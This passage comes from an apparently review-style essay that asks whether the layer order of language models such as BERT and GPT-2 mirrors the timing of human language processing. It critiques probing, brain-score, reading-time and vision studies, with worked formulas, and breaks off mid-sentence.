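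Acevedo and colleagues used a different method on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They paired sentences that had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. At each layer they measured how similar the model's activity was for the two sentences in each pair, on a scale where 0 means unrelated. Similarity between sentences with the same structure was above 0.7 in every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low at first, rose to a maximum in the central layers and fell in the last layer. Acevedo and colleagues regard this as partial confirmation of the pipeline.

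Their test material may have produced some of this order. A model can guess most parts of speech from the words alone, so two sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech already have something in common before the model uses any context. Paraphrases have different words in a different order, so layers that mainly reflect the words represent them differently, as Acevedo and colleagues point out. A test of grammar that a model could not pass word by word might well show a later rise. The sentences also had at most ten words, so the study provides little evidence about the long distances that mattered in BERT.

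A second finding depends less on this. For each sentence, Acevedo and colleagues estimated which part of the model's activity reflects structure and which part reflects meaning, then subtracted one or the other. Without the meaning part, a probe still identified the sequence of parts of speech 85% of the time, as before. Without the structure part, the probe's accuracy fell to 10%, while accuracy at matching sentences to their paraphrases rose slightly. So the model keeps the two kinds of information partly separate, but they don't follow one another in time, because grammar remains available while meaning builds up.

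In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, the newest of these studies, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) looked for a single grammatical relation. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary would leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John would. They tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families and read the middle layers with a probe and with a form of the logit lens. In models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), the lens picked out a layer about ten layers later than the probe did.

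Lu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the test had only 48 items. If it holds up, even one relation's place depends on the tool used to look for it. The tool also affects whether researchers find the relation at all. The smallest instruction-tuned Qwen3 model answered questions about sentences of the "promised" type correctly 25% of the time, while the best probe scored 90%. The probe's score is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many layers and settings.

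These studies are hard to combine into a single processing order for current models because each measures something different. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where one study reports a probe's accuracy, another the similarity between two layers, and a third a geometric property of the model's activity.

### What remains of the pipeline

The original claim is easier to defend than the number 196 makes it seem. Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the overall result before questioning its cause. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence for Dutch, both in a Dutch BERT and in a multilingual one, although it also found that part-of-speech tagging alone draws on different parts of the network. The mix of short and long examples in standard datasets also partly reflects how people write. An order that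 holds for ordinary text is therefore some evidence about how BERT handles ordinary text, even if a researcher can build a dataset that changes the order.

Tenney and colleagues also reported sentences that don't follow the sequence. In a sports report saying that a player "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to an organisation, the team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing the player smoked. A later stage had changed the result of an earlier one, which can't happen in a strict pipeline. Tenney and colleagues also warned that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses that information. Other researchers have studied how it is used by removing it.

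The claim holds up best as a rough progression, with information about single words available early and information that connects distant words taking more layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo's small transformer showed a similar progression without any human language. Whether grammar comes before meaning is much less certain, because the answer changes with the examples, the measure and which tasks researchers count as semantic.

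That limits what we can infer from BERT's order about its resemblance to people. The rough progression fits both Friederici's grammar-first theory and its rivals. These theories differ on when people use grammar and when they use meaning, and the evidence from BERT is least stable on that point.

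## Do simpler signals explain the match with the brain?

Researchers can compare a model directly with brain recordings without choosing between theories of human language processing. But the regression in such a comparison uses anything in the model's activity that helps predict the recording, including information as trivial as how many words the person has read so far.

In the best-known study of this kind, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL had the highest brain scores. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to have higher brain scores, which they took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even untrained transformers did surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture is somewhat brain-like. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large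 language models and brains*, reanalysed the same recordings and found that each of these results either depends on a flawed method or has a much simpler explanation.

### How test data leaked into the training data

Brain measurements taken close together resemble each other (autocorrelation), especially in fMRI, and partly for reasons unrelated to the text.

In one of the three datasets, ten people read passages of three or four sentences, with one fMRI measurement per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues used a shuffled split, which assigns sentences to the training or test data at random. The regression might be trained on the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage and tested on the third. It can then succeed by matching the third sentence to the other three and predicting a similar response, without capturing how the brain responds to language. A language model's activity makes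 this matching easy, because sentences from one passage share a topic and the model processes each of them with the earlier ones as context. A contiguous split prevents this by keeping all the sentences of a passage on the same side of the split, much as Zhou and colleagues did with stretches of *Harry Potter*.

A simple calculation shows how much a leak can matter. Suppose that brain activity sits a little higher or lower throughout each four-sentence passage, that these shifts make up a share $s$ of the total variance, and that the rest is noise. Predicting the response to one sentence from the average of the other three gives a correlation of

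$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s+(1-s)/3}}$$

If $s$ is 0.2, the brain score is 0.29, even though the prediction uses no information about any word. With a contiguous split, the score would be zero.

Hadidi and colleagues built a model that exploits only the leak. They gave every sentence its own feature, with the value 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others. They then blurred these features within each passage, so that neighbouring sentences overlapped but sentences from different passages did not. The model therefore encodes only which sentences were close together, with no information about their language. With shuffled splits, it matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets.

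Two models can have equal scores and still predict different parts of the brain signal, so the researchers also measured the overlap. If $R^2$ is the share of variance that a regression explains in the test data, the simple model accounts for this proportion of what the language model explains:

$$\Omega = 1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{language model}}}$$

Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 10% of the variance, the simple model 12%, and the two together 14%. GPT-2 XL adds only 2 percentage points to the simple model, so the simple model accounts for the other 8 of GPT-2 XL's 10 points, or 80%. In the actual passage recordings, the model of pure autocorrelation accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained. Some of this overlap may still involve language, since neighbouring sentences are also similar in content, but with a shuffled split we can't tell how much.

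With contiguous splits, the autocorrelation model scored zero, as it must. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed significantly higher, so its activity contains something that carries over to new passages. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores was significant only when the comparison included static word vectors such as GloVe's, which ignore context and score poorly on both, and it disappeared among the models that use context.

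The most worrying result for claims about processing order is that, in the passage data, shuffled splits favoured GPT-2 XL's early and late layers, while contiguous splits favoured the middle ones. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated, at −0.60 to −0.86 depending on how the researchers combined the activity for the words of a sentence. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layers would have picked some of the worst ones. The choice of split mattered less in the ECoG data, where the correlations were positive, at 0.52 to 0.61.

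### Word position and word rate

A contiguous split removes the leak, but a model can still predict brain activity in new passages for uninteresting reasons. Hadidi and colleagues therefore tested two very simple features: the position of a word or sentence in the text and the number of words per brain measurement. For the passages, they added GloVe word vectors.

| Recordings | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit that autocorrelation accounts for (shuffled) | Share that the simple features account for (contiguous) | Share of untrained GPT-2 XL's fit that position and word rate account for (contiguous) |
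|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading passages | over 80% | over 85% | over 98% |
| ECoG, 5 people reading 52 sentences | over 50% | over 80% | over 98% |
| fMRI, 5 people hearing 8 stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | over 98% |

Adding trained GPT-2 XL to the simple features significantly improved the prediction in only 3.4% of voxels (small volumes of brain) in the passage data and 4.7% of electrodes. The story data are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because GPT-2 XL explained almost none of their variance to begin with.

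The group's earlier preprint, *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, explains how a network with random weights can still contain useful information about a sentence's position and length. GPT-2 adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's position. Even when these vectors are random, sentences at the same place in a passage end up with similar activity. A step in the first layer also turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. The researchers added up the activity for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. In these datasets, sentence length is enough to predict some brain activity.

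This undermines the idea that the transformer architecture is inherently brain-like. It is weaker evidence about trained models, for two reasons. First, the regression has to fit 1,600 features per GPT-2 XL layer from only a few hundred sentences, which can make GPT-2 XL look worse than a model with five features. Second, position may be a proxy for language processing. The ECoG participants read eight-word sentences one word at a time, and activity at many electrodes rose from word to word, probably because the participants were putting together the meaning of the sentence. A feature that counts from one to eight will predict that rise very well. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the brain responses they predict from position reflect position itself, linguistic content that changes with position, or both.

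These signals do not seem to produce the order that Raugel and colleagues found in their MEG data, since untrained networks contain the signals but showed no temporal alignment. However, training may change how position information is spread across the layers, so a direct test would have to remove that information from a trained model's activity and check whether the order remains.

### How far the correction reaches

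The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed the group's 2025 preprint in *Open reviews* and called it "unequivocally correct" about the errors it identifies. Nastase mainly worried that readers would take the preprint as a verdict on the whole field. Many teams already used contiguous splits, and some had tested their regressions on an entirely new story. Many fMRI studies since 2016 had also controlled for word rate. Nastase has a stake in the matter, having co-authored the podcast study by Goldstein and colleagues, but the published reanalysis supports the point. Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one of 28 studies that used other recordings.

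Nastase also describes the three datasets as "oddball". They are small, and two of them consist of isolated sentences or short passages, which give a language model little context to use. The way Schrimpf and colleagues chose brain regions may have further favored simple features like position. They kept the regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Such regions may be highly active for every sentence, with little of the variation between sentences that a brain score depends on. Nastase offers this only as a possibility. The published paper lists it among its limitations but cites evidence that activity in these regions does vary reliably between sentences.

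The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, concluded that interesting connections on the three datasets were "driven largely by fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published version says that "some apparent alignment" arose this way and limits its conclusions to those datasets.

The reanalysis shows that the 2021 recordings can't support the conclusions people drew from them, and it identifies confounds that later studies should rule out. It doesn't show that the same confounds explain results from hours of natural speech. Position within a story can matter in those recordings too, since Richard Antonello and colleagues found in 2023 that fMRI signals drift during roughly the first 100 seconds. In a 30-minute podcast, though, that would affect only about 6% of the recording.

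Parra's *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* defends brain scores using part of the same passage data. The match remained when Parra compressed each fMRI response from about 200,000 values to 50, so it isn't an artefact of the number of values. It also appeared with two measures that don't fit a regression, but compare which sentences produce similar responses in the model and in the brain. As a third check, Parra compared the language models with models trained on proteins instead of language.

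These checks are useful, but they don't address the objection about leaks. The methods section describes five splits into 80% training and 20% test data without specifying whether sentences from one passage stayed together. If they didn't, compression wouldn't help, because it doesn't remove autocorrelation. The protein models wouldn't help either, since a model that wasn't trained on English can't detect that two sentences are about the same topic. In most of the next-word models, brain scores rose all the way to the last layer, which looks more like the pattern Hadidi and colleagues got from shuffled splits than the one from contiguous splits.

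Parra also removed the position vectors from the models, and brain scores fell by up to 0.4. Parra takes this to show that the models' grasp of sentence structure matters. But we would also expect the scores to fall if they depended on simpler information such as sentence length, which is harder to read from the models' activity without position vectors.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) gives the most negative assessment of brain scores. To pass Jia's audit, L-PACT, a model must do more than predict brain activity. Among other things, it must beat strong control features and reproduce the pattern seen when one brain recording is compared with another. Jia applied the audit mainly to three collections of ECoG, MEG and similar recordings. None of the 146 combinations in the final analysis passed, and in every case a control explained the apparent match. The audit can give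 a positive result, since it detected an artificial signal Jia had planted.

The audit shouldn't count for much, though. Only 35 of its 414 comparisons of predictive accuracy had a correlation above zero, even before any controls. Other teams have predicted activity in similar recordings many times, so the processed data that Jia used may have lost much of the signal. In the podcast recordings, even the comparison of one listener's brain with another's failed the test, so we could hardly expect a language model to do better. A model also had to beat the best of eight kinds of control. If all eight were as good as the model, the model would come first by chance only one time in nine, so the test would often miss a small real advantage. Jia limits the conclusion to the data analysed, and the audit doesn't test whether deeper layers match later brain activity.

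### Similar scores from every layer

A brain score can be free of all these problems and still provide no evidence of a shared order. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, by Ni Yang, Rui He and colleagues, is the fMRI study of people listening to *The Little Prince*. They looked for an order across brain regions, and avoided the leak by fitting their regressions to eight of the audiobook's nine parts and testing them on the ninth.

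The researchers divided the brain into 416 regions and found the layer of multilingual BERT that best predicted each one. If a model's depth corresponds to the route from sensory areas to association areas (which combine information from many sources), early layers should fit best near the auditory cortex and deep layers further along. Instead, early layers fit best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal areas for English and in visual areas at the back of the brain for French. In most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted brain activity. The layers' internal activity became steadily less similar the further apart they were, so the similar fits weren't due to the layers being copies of each other.

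Context helps BERT predict brain activity somewhat. The finding that it brought no consistent advantage came from a comparison with FastText, another set of static word vectors, which predicted brain activity as well as BERT's last layer or better. But FastText and BERT also differ in their training and vocabulary. For a cleaner test, Yang and colleagues compared BERT's last layer with the model's own input, which doesn't yet reflect context. The last layer predicted better and added information in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input added none. These regions weren't especially the ones that neuroscientists associate with processing context.

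This is strong evidence against the idea that each layer has its own place in the brain, at least for these models and this story. It directly conflicts with earlier fMRI studies that reported such a progression. It conflicts much less with the timing studies, because fMRI is too slow to show a sequence that lasts half a second. Goldstein and colleagues also found the whole sequence of layers within single brain areas. If every area runs through the whole sequence, fMRI would blur the steps together, and all layers should predict all areas about equally well, which is roughly what happened.

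The choice of models also matters. BERT was an unlikely candidate because it showed no temporal alignment in the MEG study. Yang and colleagues repeated the English analysis with two models that read only from left to right. GPT-2's layers differed as little as BERT's. The layers of Mistral, a larger model, differed more, but only in some areas and without a progression from sensory to association areas. All the models processed one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, which is probably too little context for strong temporal alignment. The brain scores were also low, averaging at most 0.038 in any of the large brain networks, which makes differences between layers hard to detect.

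### Brain activity before a word begins

The case for a shared order in time therefore rests on ECoG and MEG, but some of the match in these recordings occurs before the listener has heard the word. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein and colleagues could use GloVe vectors to predict activity at 160 electrodes up to 800 milliseconds before a word began, although the prediction was best 150 to 200 milliseconds after it began. The early match was stronger for predictable words. They concluded that the brain represents upcoming words.

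*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows how the relations between neighbouring words could produce the early match without any prediction. Suppose the brain responds only to the word it has just heard, and one feature of that word has a correlation of $r$ with brain activity. If the same feature has a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbouring words, and the next word's feature is related to brain activity only through the current word's, then the next word's feature will have a correlation of $\rho r$ with brain activity. With $r=0.2$ and $\rho=0.3$, that is 0.06, even though the brain isn't predicting anything. Real encoding models use many features and fit new weights at each time point, so they can pick up these relations in more ways.

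To test this, Schönmann and colleagues replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything. Yet both supposed signs of prediction appeared: word vectors "predicted" the sound before each word began, and did so better for predictable words. Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out such effects by removing from each word's vector whatever the previous word could explain. The same correction did not eliminate the effect in the sound, even in the podcast from the 2022 study. The correction changes the word vectors but leaves the relations between words in the recording, so the regression can learn them again from there.

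This doesn't rule out that the brain predicts words, and Schönmann and colleagues don't claim it does. They propose that activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if the match is stronger than it is for a passive signal such as sound, and in their data it wasn't. In a commentary on the study, Antonello adds that encoding models can only show correlations and that claims about mechanisms need experiments that intervene.

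*Reassessing prediction in the brain* fits a regression to brain activity at one moment and tests it at another. If the brain activates a word's representation in advance, a regression fitted after the word begins should also work before it. It mostly didn't. One reviewer objected that a prediction need not use the same neural code as the word itself, since it might be more abstract or cover several possible words at once. The researchers replied with a second analysis. Adding the next word's features to the model didn't improve its predictions until people had heard that word. This analysis should also have detected an abstract prediction, as long as a linear regression could pick it up.

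The dispute affects temporal alignment less than one might think. At the temporal pole, the match with layer 1 of GPT-2 XL peaked about 100 milliseconds before a word began, but in the study by Goldstein and colleagues that layer mostly represents the previous word. Words in the podcast came every 360 milliseconds on average, so the peak fell roughly 260 milliseconds after the previous word began, an ordinary time for a response to a word the listener has already heard. Prediction isn't needed to explain the early peak, and the order of the peaks remains even if the brain doesn't predict.

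The order itself is harder to explain. The model's layers go from representing the previous word to representing the next one, and the sound of the podcast also moves from one word to the next. Running the timing analysis on the sound instead of the brain might therefore also show deeper layers matching later moments, simply because those layers represent a later word. The control with interpolated layers addressed part of this worry, but it still compared the artificial layers with a brain rather than with the sound.

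One result from the podcast study suggests that sound alone doesn't produce the order. The middle superior temporal gyrus is the area nearest the early auditory cortex, so it should follow the sound most closely, but it showed the weakest order of the four areas. Some order did appear there when the analysis included all words. Running the whole analysis on the sound would show how much of the order comes from the sequence of words. Only an order clearly stronger than that would be evidence about how the brain processes the words.

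## Does depth in a network track human time?

Testing against reading times avoids some of these problems, because people read in silence and the usual regressions give each layer only a few weights instead of thousands. If depth in a network corresponds to time in a person, early layers should best fit measures of an early moment in reading, and deeper layers should best fit slower measures. A looser version is that inputs that take a model more layers also take people more time. Most of the evidence supports the looser version, which could hold even if people and models took their steps in different orders.

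### Early layers and fast measures

Kuribayashi and colleagues tested 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Their regressions controlled for the length and frequency of each word and of the two words before it, and for the surprisal of those two preceding words.

The clearest comparison uses Natural Stories, a set of ten edited texts. One group read them at their own pace, and another did the Maze task on them. The table shows how much surprisal from each fifth of the network improved the regression's log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over the models. It also includes N400 recordings from the UCL corpus, a set of sentences from novels.

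| Human measure | Lens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | Logit | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| | Tuned | 16.9 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Maze times, Natural Stories | Logit | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| | Tuned | 9.7 | 17.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| N400, UCL corpus | Logit | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
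| | Tuned | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |

With either lens, deeper layers fit self-paced reading times worse and Maze times better. The texts are the same, so the difference has to come from the task or the people. The two lenses disagree on the N400, where the logit lens fits well in the early and late layers and less well in between.

Researchers often record the N400 only on the last word of a sentence, so Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the last words of sentences and clauses. The best fit for the UCL recordings was then in the last fifth of the network with both lenses. But the lenses now gave different results for self-paced reading in Natural Stories, where the best fit was in the first fifth with the logit lens and in the last fifth with the tuned lens.

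In a regression across 15,833 combinations of dataset, model and layer, the fit to Maze times and to the N400 rose significantly more with depth than the fit to gaze durations (p < 0.001). These combinations are far from independent, though, since neighbouring layers resemble each other and only two of the datasets use the Maze task. The pattern also varies between datasets. Under the logit lens, the best fit to the N400 is in the last fifth of layers for three of the eight sets of recordings, the fourth fifth for two, the third for one and the first for two. Gaze durations usually fit early layers best, but for one set of complicated sentences the best fit was in the last fifth under both lenses.

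Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested other measures on the UCL corpus, and the link between depth and time did not hold. Second-pass gaze duration, the time people spend on a word when they return to it, is slow by definition, but it fit the first fifth of the network far better than the last (242 against 4 with the logit lens). The P600, a brain response measured 500 to 700 milliseconds after a word appeared, also fit the first fifth best, under both lenses. With the logit lens, the first fifth was the best fit for all six brain responses they tested, from the earliest (125 to 175 milliseconds) to the latest (600 to 700). They conclude that the pattern holds mainly for the four well-established measures: self-paced reading, first-pass gaze duration, the N400 and Maze times.

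### Context as an alternative to time

These exceptions make more sense if depth tracks the use of context. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from shallower layers more closely resembled that of a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before it (a correlation of −0.92 between depth and resemblance). Surprisal from deeper layers was closer to that of OPT-66B, their most accurate model, which uses the whole context (a correlation of 0.95).

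They connect this to working memory. In ordinary reading, people can move on after using little of the context, but the Maze task forces them to use more. Early layers would then fit ordinary reading because they use about as much context as people do, and the final layers would fit it badly because they predict too well. Consistent with this, the best internal layer's advantage over the last layer was largest for long, rare words, which large models often predict better than people can.

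If that is right, a match between an early layer and a fast measure needn't involve time. One could check by replacing the layers with a series of n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences. A bigram model uses one earlier word, a trigram model two, and so on. The short-context models should fit gaze durations best and the long-context ones should fit Maze times best, even though none of these models has layers. The first half of this prediction looks plausible, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports an advantage for models of roughly this kind.

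The time account may agree with the other explanation, if people bring in more context as they process a word. But then second-pass gaze duration should fit deep layers, since readers who return to a word have usually seen more of the sentence.

The best layer depends on the sentence as well as the measure. Garden-path sentences, like the one about the defendant examined by the lawyer, first lead readers towards the wrong structure. In a 2026 follow-up, *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Alex Warstadt and two colleagues found that shallow layers fit ordinary reading best, but deeper layers better capture the difficulty of garden-path sentences. The change in a word's probability between the first and last layers also helped to explain self-paced reading times for these sentences. A single conversion from layers to milliseconds therefore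 can't work for both kinds of text.

A model that predicts reading times well on ordinary text may not do so on difficult grammar, even at its last layer. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), von der Malsburg and Padó cite evidence that surprisal predicts much less slowing in garden-path sentences than readers show, although *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that some models can account for the slowing. Von der Malsburg and Padó tested eleven models on a different problem, errors in subject-verb agreement. People read the ungrammatical verb in "The slogan on the posters were designed" faster than they would after "poster", because the nearby plural makes "were" seem less wrong. All eleven models showed this effect. When the misleading noun was outside a relative clause instead, the models'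 results differed, and none matched the human pattern.

### One model, two answers

Even in ordinary text, the layer that best predicts human reading times depends on what researchers take from it. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) used mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers, to predict how long people looked at each word. They used all 2,048 numbers in a layer's activity in one analysis and only the layer's logit-lens surprisal in another. For the same English readers and words from the Provo corpus, a set of short passages, layer 2 gave the best predictions from activity and layer 24 gave the best predictions from surprisal.

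Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that depth may align with the stages of reading, because early-layer activity predicted the first fixation on a word and the gaze duration better than surprisal did. But in Provo, layer 2's activity fit best for all three measures, including total reading time, which counts all later looks at the word. Surprisal predicted total reading time better than any layer's activity did. Results from the MECO corpus, which covers several languages, were mixed. In Greek, the best layer moved from 2 for the first fixation to 24 for gaze duration and total reading time, but in Hebrew it was 1 or 2 for all three measures.

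Early layers may do well here because they hold a lot of information about which word is present, and a reader's first fixation depends heavily on the word itself. An untrained network might provide some of that information too, but Tsipidi and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test one. When they shuffled the reading times across words and refit the regressions, the predictions became worse, as expected, but the curve of error across the layers kept some of its shape. Part of that curve therefore probably reflects how well regression works on each layer's activity, regardless of what is being predicted.

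The best evidence for a real difference between early and late measures comes from people reading in a second language. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, compared first-pass gaze duration with total gaze duration, using the same readers and texts for both. They tested 12 fairly recent models with the logit lens and summarised each curve by its weighted average depth,

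$$PD=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N}k\,g_k}{N\sum_{k=1}^{N}g_k}$$

where $g_k$ is how much surprisal from layer $k$ improves the regression and $N$ is the number of layers. Among readers with large vocabularies, total gaze duration had the greater depth in all 12 models, by 0.05 on average. Among readers with small vocabularies, it did in 10 of the 12, by 0.03 on average.

The direction is consistent, but the shift is small, about four layers in an 80-layer model. A network whose layers all fit equally well would score just over 0.5, and the models scored between 0.49 and 0.68, so the curves are spread widely over the network. The 12 models also share one set of readers and texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 12 separate experiments would be.

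Vocabulary had a separate effect on depth. For first-pass gaze, depth was greater for readers with small vocabularies than for those with large ones in 10 of the 12 models, by 0.024 on average. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that readers with small vocabularies rely more on context because they recognise words less automatically. Their explanation fits the context account at least as well as the time account.

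Besides its layers, Mamba has another candidate for a model's version of time, the step size it computes for each word. The step size controls how Mamba updates its running summary of the text and, unlike the number of layers, can vary from word to word. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) treats the step size as a processing time and uses it to predict reading times directly.

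### Changing an answer between layers

Decisions show more directly than reading times whether the content of processing changes in the same order in networks and people. Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models and two vision models on six tasks: recalling capital cities, recognising them, sorting animals into categories, resisting gender stereotypes, judging simple logical arguments and recognising distorted images. All but the image task included questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether a whale is a fish.

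They call one of their measures "change of mind". Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the log probability of the right answer at layer $\ell$ minus that of the wrong one, so that a negative value means the wrong answer leads. If the wrong answer never leads, the measure is zero. Otherwise, in a network with $L$ layers, it is

$$\mathrm{CoM}=\min(0,\Delta_L)-\min_{\ell}\Delta_\ell$$

Suppose the values over five layers are −1, −3, −2, 1 and 4. The change of mind is 3, the size of the wrong answer's greatest lead. The time to decision is layer 4, from which the right answer stays ahead. If the last value were −2 instead of 4, the change of mind would be 1, because the model would recover only part of the way. The time to decision would then be 5, the value Hu and colleagues assign when the model never settles on the right answer.

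Models generally settled on an answer later when there was a tempting alternative. The change of mind was also generally larger, but not for stereotypes or logical arguments. It was largest in medium-sized models, whether or not the question contained a tempting alternative. This weakens the comparison with human intuition and reflection, because a change of mind can't come from overcoming a tempting alternative when there isn't one. The largest models settled earliest, and a tempting alternative delayed them less.

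Hu and colleagues then tested whether such measures help predict how people respond. The human data included response times, typing corrections and the path of the mouse as people chose an answer. The baseline used four properties of the model's final output, including its uncertainty and the probability it assigned to the right answer. Adding a measure of what happened across the layers often improved the predictions, though many combinations of model and human measure showed no relationship. The added measure also helped in the vision models. Larger models predicted people's responses better in some tasks and worse in others, such as sorting animals.

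These results show that the intermediate layers contain useful information about human effort, but they don't always show that the order of those layers matters. If the values at the first four layers in the example were reordered to −2, 1, −3, −1, the change of mind would still be 3, although the time to decision would move to layer 5. Several other measures add up a quantity over all the layers, and the sum doesn't depend on their order.

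### How late a prediction settles

Riccio and Maturo built their study around the order of the layers. If $s_i$ is a word's surprisal at layer $i$ of $L$, with $s_0$ for the input to the first layer, their measure of how late the prediction forms, the resolution depth, is

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L}v_i\,|s_i-s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}|s_i-s_{i-1}|},\qquad v_i=\frac{i-\tfrac12}{L}$$

A word's depth is the average position of the changes in its surprisal, weighted by their size. In a four-layer network, a word whose surprisal goes 10, 4, 3, 3, 2 has a depth of 0.25, while one that goes 10, 9, 9, 8, 2 has a depth of 0.75. Both words end with a surprisal of 2, so a researcher who looked only at the output would treat them as the same.

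Riccio and Maturo used the tuned lens on ten models and eight English reading corpora totaling 81,957 words. Their controls included length, frequency, bigram surprisal, final surprisal, the model's uncertainty, total change across layers and the surprisal from the best single layer. They chose that layer using only the training texts and tested every regression on held-out texts, whereas Kuribayashi and colleagues chose and evaluated their layers on the same data.

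People read late-resolving words, and the words that followed them, more slowly. Resolution depth improved the regression's predictions of reading time by 0.26 millinats per word (p = 0.001), about 2% of the gain from surprisal. A millinat is a thousandth of a nat, the unit of log-likelihood, so the improvement made the typical reading time about 0.03% more probable under the regression. In the corpus where GPT-2 showed the strongest effect, an increase of one standard deviation in depth added 0.6% to 1.3% to the time before readers moved past a word, or roughly 1.5 to 3 milliseconds for a word that takes 250 milliseconds.

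An effect this small could easily be specific to a few texts. Treating the corpora as a sample of all those that might have been used gave an average effect of only 0.07, which was not significant (p = 0.37). The gains for GPT-2 and Pythia each depended on a single corpus. GECO, an entire Agatha Christie novel and by far the largest corpus, showed almost no effect.

Part of the problem is that adding any useless variable to a regression makes its predictions on new data slightly worse, especially in a small corpus. Resolution depth computed from layers in random order has the same penalty, so the difference between the real and shuffled versions isolates what the order contributes. That difference was positive in seven of the eight corpora and averaged 0.23 (p = 0.016). This is the most direct evidence in the reading studies that the order of the layers contains information about human effort.

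However, when Riccio and Maturo replaced resolution depth with a word's average surprisal over all the layers, which does not depend on the order of the middle layers, the gain was 0.14. Adding resolution depth to the average brought a further 0.10, which was not significant (p = 0.067). If surprisal falls steadily through the network, a high average already means that it fell late, so the two measures are hard to separate. Still, readers may be responding to roughly how surprising a word is with less context, and the timing of the change may matter little.

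The untrained baseline is also limited, because it was measured only with the logit lens. With that lens, four untrained networks gained nothing, while trained models gained 0.22. This is a useful control, because untrained networks can also settle their top-ranked words in a regular order. But most of the trained models' logit-lens gain came from the first step of the network. Without that step, the gain was 0.01 with the logit lens and 0.19 with the tuned lens, and nobody has made tuned lenses for the untrained networks. The existing tuned lenses for trained models are also poor, according to a later version of the paper that introduced them.

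Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for their result. People may need more effort to process a word when predicting it takes more computation, which would be a real parallel between depth and effort. Or the probability that governs human reading may lie somewhere between the predictions of different layers, in which case the path through the layers merely gives a better estimate of that probability. They propose an experiment that varies the computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability the same.

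### Hard for both

The correlation between layers and response times looks much stronger in vision. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa showed people two images of the same object from different angles and one of another object, and asked them to pick out the different object. For each trial they found the solution layer, the earliest layer from which the right answer remained a vision model's top choice. Across groups of trials, the solution layer correlated with people's response times at 0.80.

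That figure compares the averages of 19 groups, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual trials. If single trials have a correlation of $r$, and each group contains $n$ trials with the same solution layer, the correlation between group averages is roughly

$$r_{\text{group}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}$$

When trials are averaged in groups of 80, a correlation of only 0.15 between single trials is enough to produce a correlation of 0.80 between the group averages. Bonnen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.159 after controlling for the model's confidence. Its p-value implies about 1,500 data points, so it must have been calculated from something close to single trials. The drop from 0.80 to 0.159 may therefore be due more to the lack of averaging than to the control for confidence.

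They acknowledge that the match may reflect shared difficulty instead of a shared method. Two objects that look very alike are hard to tell apart for any system that does the task well. A person spends four seconds looking back and forth between the images to gather more information, which the model can't do in its single pass through the layers. The depth the model needs and the time a person needs could both increase with difficulty even if the two processes have little else in common.

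Controlling for the model's confidence only partly solves this problem, because confidence is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Suppose that the solution layer and the response time each correlate at 0.7 with the true difficulty of a trial and are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If confidence correlates with difficulty at 0.8, and its errors are independent, it correlates with each of the other two at 0.56. After controlling for it, the remaining correlation is

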